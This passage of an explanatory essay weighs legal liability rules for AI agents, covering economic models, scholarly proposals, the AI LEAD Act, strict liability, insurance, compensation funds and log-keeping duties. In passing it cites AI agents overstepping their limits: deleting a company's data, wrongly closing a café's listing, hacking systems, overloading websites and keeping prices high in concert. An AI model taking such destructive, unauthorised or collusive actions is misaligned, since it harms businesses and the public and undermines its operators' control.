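When the system starts at 50%, the accountant's check prevents so much harm that the accountant should be liable. At 90%, even a liable accountant wouldn't spend $200 on the check, so the advice becomes safer only if the developer is liable. At 80%, developer liability produces the larger net gain even though it harms more clients, because a more reliable system finds more valid deductions and the accountant saves the cost of checking. A lawmaker who cared more about clients' losses than accountants' fees might choose differently.

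The model applies better to AI advice than to AI actions. An accountant can check a recommended deduction before claiming it, but checking a deletion that an AI has already made is too late to prevent it. The model also assumes that either party can pay for any harm and that the parties do not shift the loss back by contract, as liability caps do.

The model's conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that buyers cannot see how reliable the system is. De Chiara and colleagues find that if buyers could see this, making the expert liable would give the best result, because the developer could charge for its improvements. Trustworthy public tests of agents could therefore give developers some of the same incentive to improve reliability that liability would. In the model, a deployer that bears its own loss, as PocketOS did, behaves like a liable expert.

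De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay only if the expert checked the advice. This rule leads experts to check more than is worthwhile, sometimes just to shift the liability to the developer. It would also be hard to apply, since a court would have to distinguish a real check from a click on an approval button.

### When people stop paying attention

De Chiara and colleagues assume that people check whenever it is in their interest. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, assume instead that people become less attentive as a system requires less input from them. For example, a driver who must suddenly take over from an autopilot may not be watching the road.

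In their example, one version of a system needs human help 60% of the time and a more autonomous version needs it 20%. Each intervention causes more harm with the autonomous version, because the user has stopped concentrating. Even so, the autonomous version's total cost to society is 39 per user, compared with 41 for the other version and 50 without AI.

If users bear the harm, the manufacturer earns more from the less autonomous version. If the manufacturer pays for the harm and charges a price that everyone will accept, the better, more autonomous version becomes more profitable. But the manufacturer can earn more still by raising the price and selling only to the three-quarters of users who foresee the harm they might cause and will pay to avoid it. The other quarter go without a system that would have made them safer. If development costs were slightly higher, the manufacturer might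 not build the system at all.

Both papers find that liability makes developers invest more, but one finds that it also leads to less checking, and the other that it leads to fewer users. Sharing the loss could reduce both drawbacks. It works best for precautions that can be taken to a greater or lesser degree, such as testing by the developer. If the precaution is a single $600 backup, bearing half the loss may not give either party enough reason to pay for it.

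### Where legal scholars would place the loss

Herbosch thinks tort law needs adjustment rather than replacement, and regards the developer as generally the least-cost avoider. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that developers should be strictly liable for the harm their agents cause, except when the deployer made a free and informed choice to take the risk, or when the system's benefits go largely to people who do not pay for them, as with self-driving cars.

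Courts could move towards this result without a new statute. They could treat inadequate training of an AI system as a manufacturing defect instead of a design defect, which would make liability strict. When they ask whether a safer design was available, they could include having a person do the task among the alternatives. Deployers would remain liable for negligence, but the law would expect more care from those who understood the risk better.

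Treating inadequate training as a manufacturing defect may achieve less than intended. A court would still have to decide what counts as inadequate, and if it asked what a reasonable developer would have done, the test would again be close to negligence. Herbosch lists the failure to cover economic harm among product law's shortcomings, but this change would leave the economic loss rule in place, so a business that lost only money would still need a separate change in the law.

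Segal (2026) argues in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* that looking for the least-cost avoider now misleads courts, because the doctor, driver or loan officer closest to the harm looks able to prevent it but has little control over the system that caused it. Segal would place liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best able to observe, evaluate and control a risk across many uses. Signs that a party fits this role include control over training data and monitoring, and the ability to see failures among all users instead of just one.

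Segal and Herbosch would often choose the same defendant, because the developer usually controls the training data. They could differ over a case like PocketOS. Railway saw deletion requests from all its customers, and Anysphere could learn how its agents behaved for many users, so either might be the best governor of that risk, and each would probably argue that the other was. If a student runs a downloaded model on a private computer, no company can observe what it does, and Segal's test doesn't clearly identify a defendant.

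Kolt (2026) doubts in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of managing human representatives will work on AI agents. An employer can offer a bonus or threaten dismissal, but an AI agent does not necessarily care about money. Programming it to care about its own wealth would create the conflicts of interest that employers try to avoid. An agent's failures also tend to come from incompetence more than disloyalty, so rewards would address the wrong problem. People cannot watch agents that act at great speed and scale, and AI systems used to monitor them may fail in the same ways.

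These doubts concern incentives for software, not for companies. Kolt supports liability for companies and would allocate it according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. But he warns against simply copying the law on human representatives, under which an employer's liability depends partly on control. Deployers who left their agents unsupervised, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, could then avoid liability. Kolt also warns that if specialised agents are held to a higher standard than general ones, large developers might stop making them and leave the work to companies with less money to spend on safety.

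### Declaring AI a product

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would settle by statute whether AI is a product. In a statement published by Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin said that letting victims sue would force companies to design for safety.

The bill's definition of "developer" includes anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies an AI system, so it covers vendors too. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product, and strictly liable for defects that make it unreasonably dangerous. A plaintiff challenging a design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, much as under the Restatement.

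Two other provisions of the bill would change more. One counts financial injury as harm, which would remove the main obstacle for people who lose only money. The other makes contract terms unenforceable if they "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability to a deployer. In the accounting example, a court might refuse to apply the $2,000 cap to a $50,000 deletion. The $60 approval step would then save the vendor $500 a year instead of $20.

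However, the bill may not let businesses use its new right to sue. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who can sue includes only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. A café owner who trades in their own name could probably sue, but PocketOS might not be able to because it is a company.

The bill also limits deployers' liability. They are liable if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it, but not if they use it as its developer intended. The marketing company would therefore owe the café nothing, although it could prevent the mistake with a phone call. The agent's vendor would pay instead, if the café could prove a defect. The bill's main drawback is that deployers would have less reason to be careful.

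A deployer can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This gives businesses a reason to buy from developers that can pay damages, but it would do little about a student developer who has only $1,000.

Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. That could help past victims, but it cannot change how careful anyone was beforehand. State law would survive except where it conflicts with the bill, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

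PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to introduce it again.

Other proposals appeared in autumn 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. The Senate draft's duty of care could help the café if it covered strangers' financial losses, but the bill could also displace California's AB 316.

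### Strict liability

Like Shavell, *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that negligence law encourages too much risky activity, even if judges and juries apply the Hand formula accurately. Strict liability would correct this, but its other effects depend on who is liable.

Strict liability for deployers would work well for the café if it covered pure economic loss. The marketing company would pay much less for the phone calls than for the mistakes, and it would think harder about which tasks to give the agent. But some small businesses might give up useful agents because they could not afford a rare large loss. The vendor would also gain less from making its agent safer.

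Strict liability for developers would cover more of the harm caused by anonymous users and people without assets, because the developer is easier to find and has more money. If a student's agent broke into a company's systems, the model's developer would pay. Because the developer cannot supervise downloaded copies, it might stop releasing free models, even for people who use them safely. Strict liability would not affect two sellers whose agents keep prices high unless the law also treated those prices as a harm.

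Some senators want a special rule for hacking. Hawley presented the idea at a hearing on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) calls this a break with much of his party and the White House. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that by the next day he and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill. It would make both operators and developers liable, in civil and criminal law, when agents hack. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal penalties could also influence the student, who has little money to lose. But punishing people for break-ins they did not intend would depart sharply from existing computer-crime law.

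Even strict liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than everything the developer owns. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes charging developers earlier, when a smaller accident reveals that their system could have caused an uninsurable disaster. Suppose an accident costs its victim $1 million and reveals a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The developer would owe the catastrophe's expected cost, $100 million, on top of the victim's loss.

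The idea gives developers a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for, but a court would have little evidence for estimating such a tiny probability. It would probably also have to award the extra sum as punitive damages. These would be 100 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional.

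### Compulsory insurance

Requiring insurance would help most with people who cannot pay for the harm they cause. For the student with $1,000, a policy would cost about $500 to cover the expected damage, plus the insurer's expenses. The insurance would compensate the victim, but the student would be more careful only if the insurer could check whether the agent's internet access was restricted and charge less if it was.

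Compulsory insurance could make operators of AI agents less careful. Cohen and Dehejia's study of American traffic deaths found that wider car insurance coverage led to more deaths, because insured drivers had less to lose. An insurance requirement would also be harder to enforce for agents than for cars, since police can check a car's number plate but can't see what is running on a student's computer. Kolt discusses identifiers that would reveal an agent's involvement in an activity. Websites could use these to demand proof of insurance, but an operator could avoid the requirement by leaving the identifier off.

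A legal duty to buy insurance does the most harm when insurers cannot price the risk. In the earlier example, insurance against a faulty update to a shared model cost about $5,000 a year for an expected loss of $1,000. Requiring firms to buy it would make many of them abandon agents that were worth using. If no insurer offered a policy, the duty would effectively ban those agents.

A cap on liability can make a risk insurable by keeping insurance affordable, but it leaves the operator with less reason to prevent the worst accidents. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with liability capped at €2 million for death or injury. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act limits the total liability of nuclear reactor operators. It also requires them to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if an accident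 costs more than that insurance covers.

Herbosch suggests compulsory insurance for a different purpose, which is to spread the cost of accidents among everyone who benefits from a technology. If self-driving cars make the roads safer for everyone, their makers and users should not have to bear all the cost of the accidents that remain. Such a scheme would encourage useful activity, but it would weaken the makers' reason to prevent accidents unless contributions depended on safety.

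### Compensation schemes

A victim could also claim from a public scheme without having to prove that anyone was careless. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal scheme for physical harm from AI, modelled on the workers' compensation that American employers provide. Officials rather than courts would decide claims. Victims would receive benefits on a fixed scale and could not sue under state tort law for the same harm.

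The scheme would suit the worker injured by a misdirected warehouse robot, but it would not help the café. Logue reaches a different conclusion for financial and legal AI, where the developer or adviser may be the cheapest cost avoider for careless advice or mistakes in carrying out a task. Logue also requires the remaining risk to be insurable, so that companies can reasonably include its cost in their prices. A faulty update that harmed thousands of people at once would not meet that requirement.

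Whether such a scheme encourages care depends on who pays for it. Workers' compensation generally charges larger employers more if their workers have more accidents. A fund with equal contributions gives each contributor less reason to prevent losses. If 100 vendors shared all losses equally, a vendor that built an approval step that prevented $500 in losses would reduce its own contribution by only $5, so it would not spend $60 to build one.

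A fund could do most for victims who do not know whom to sue. In the United Kingdom, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which is funded by insurers, compensates victims of untraced drivers. A similar fund could compensate a small company whose website was overloaded by an unidentified agent. But careful operators would ultimately pay for it, and the operator who caused the damage would have no new reason to prevent it.

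### The AI Liability Directive and duties to keep logs

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove. It would have applied to claims under each country's own fault-based law, alongside the product directive. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, and that the AI's output had caused the harm, the court could have presumed that the breach had influenced the output. The company could then have tried to prove otherwise.

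This would have changed the incentives of both developers and deployers. Unlike the product directive, it would also have helped businesses, though only where national law covered their loss. French law compensates for pure economic loss much more readily than German law does, so the same café might have won in Lyon but lost in Munich. The main burden would have fallen on careful companies that could not explain what their systems had done. Some might have withdrawn useful systems to avoid the risk.

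In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Industry groups had argued that the EU's newer rules on AI and defective products made the directive unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, criticised the decision. De Chiara and colleagues say the withdrawal caused part of the uncertainty that remains in European law.

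Herbosch points out that shifting the burden of proof would also have encouraged companies to keep careful logs, because they would have needed the logs to defend themselves. Lawmakers can also require logs directly. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, although an amendment has postponed this duty until at least December 2027. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs were missing.

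Logs could make a large difference when the operator is hard to find. In the example of the overloaded website, the deployer had only a 5% chance of being identified, so it would not spend $100 to limit its agent's requests. If a duty to keep logs and identify agents raised that chance to 50%, the deployer would expect to pay $200, so it would spend the $100. The duty would need to cover the companies that host models and websites, because an operator who wants to hide will not keep honest records.

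Storing detailed logs costs money, and the logs may contain personal data that someone could steal. Companies may also record as little as the law allows, because a victim could use the records against them. A duty to keep logs therefore works only if missing records cost a company more than incriminating ones. The victim also needs a valid claim. Even with a complete record of why the marketing company's agent closed the wrong café, the company would probably owe the café's owner nothing under current American law.
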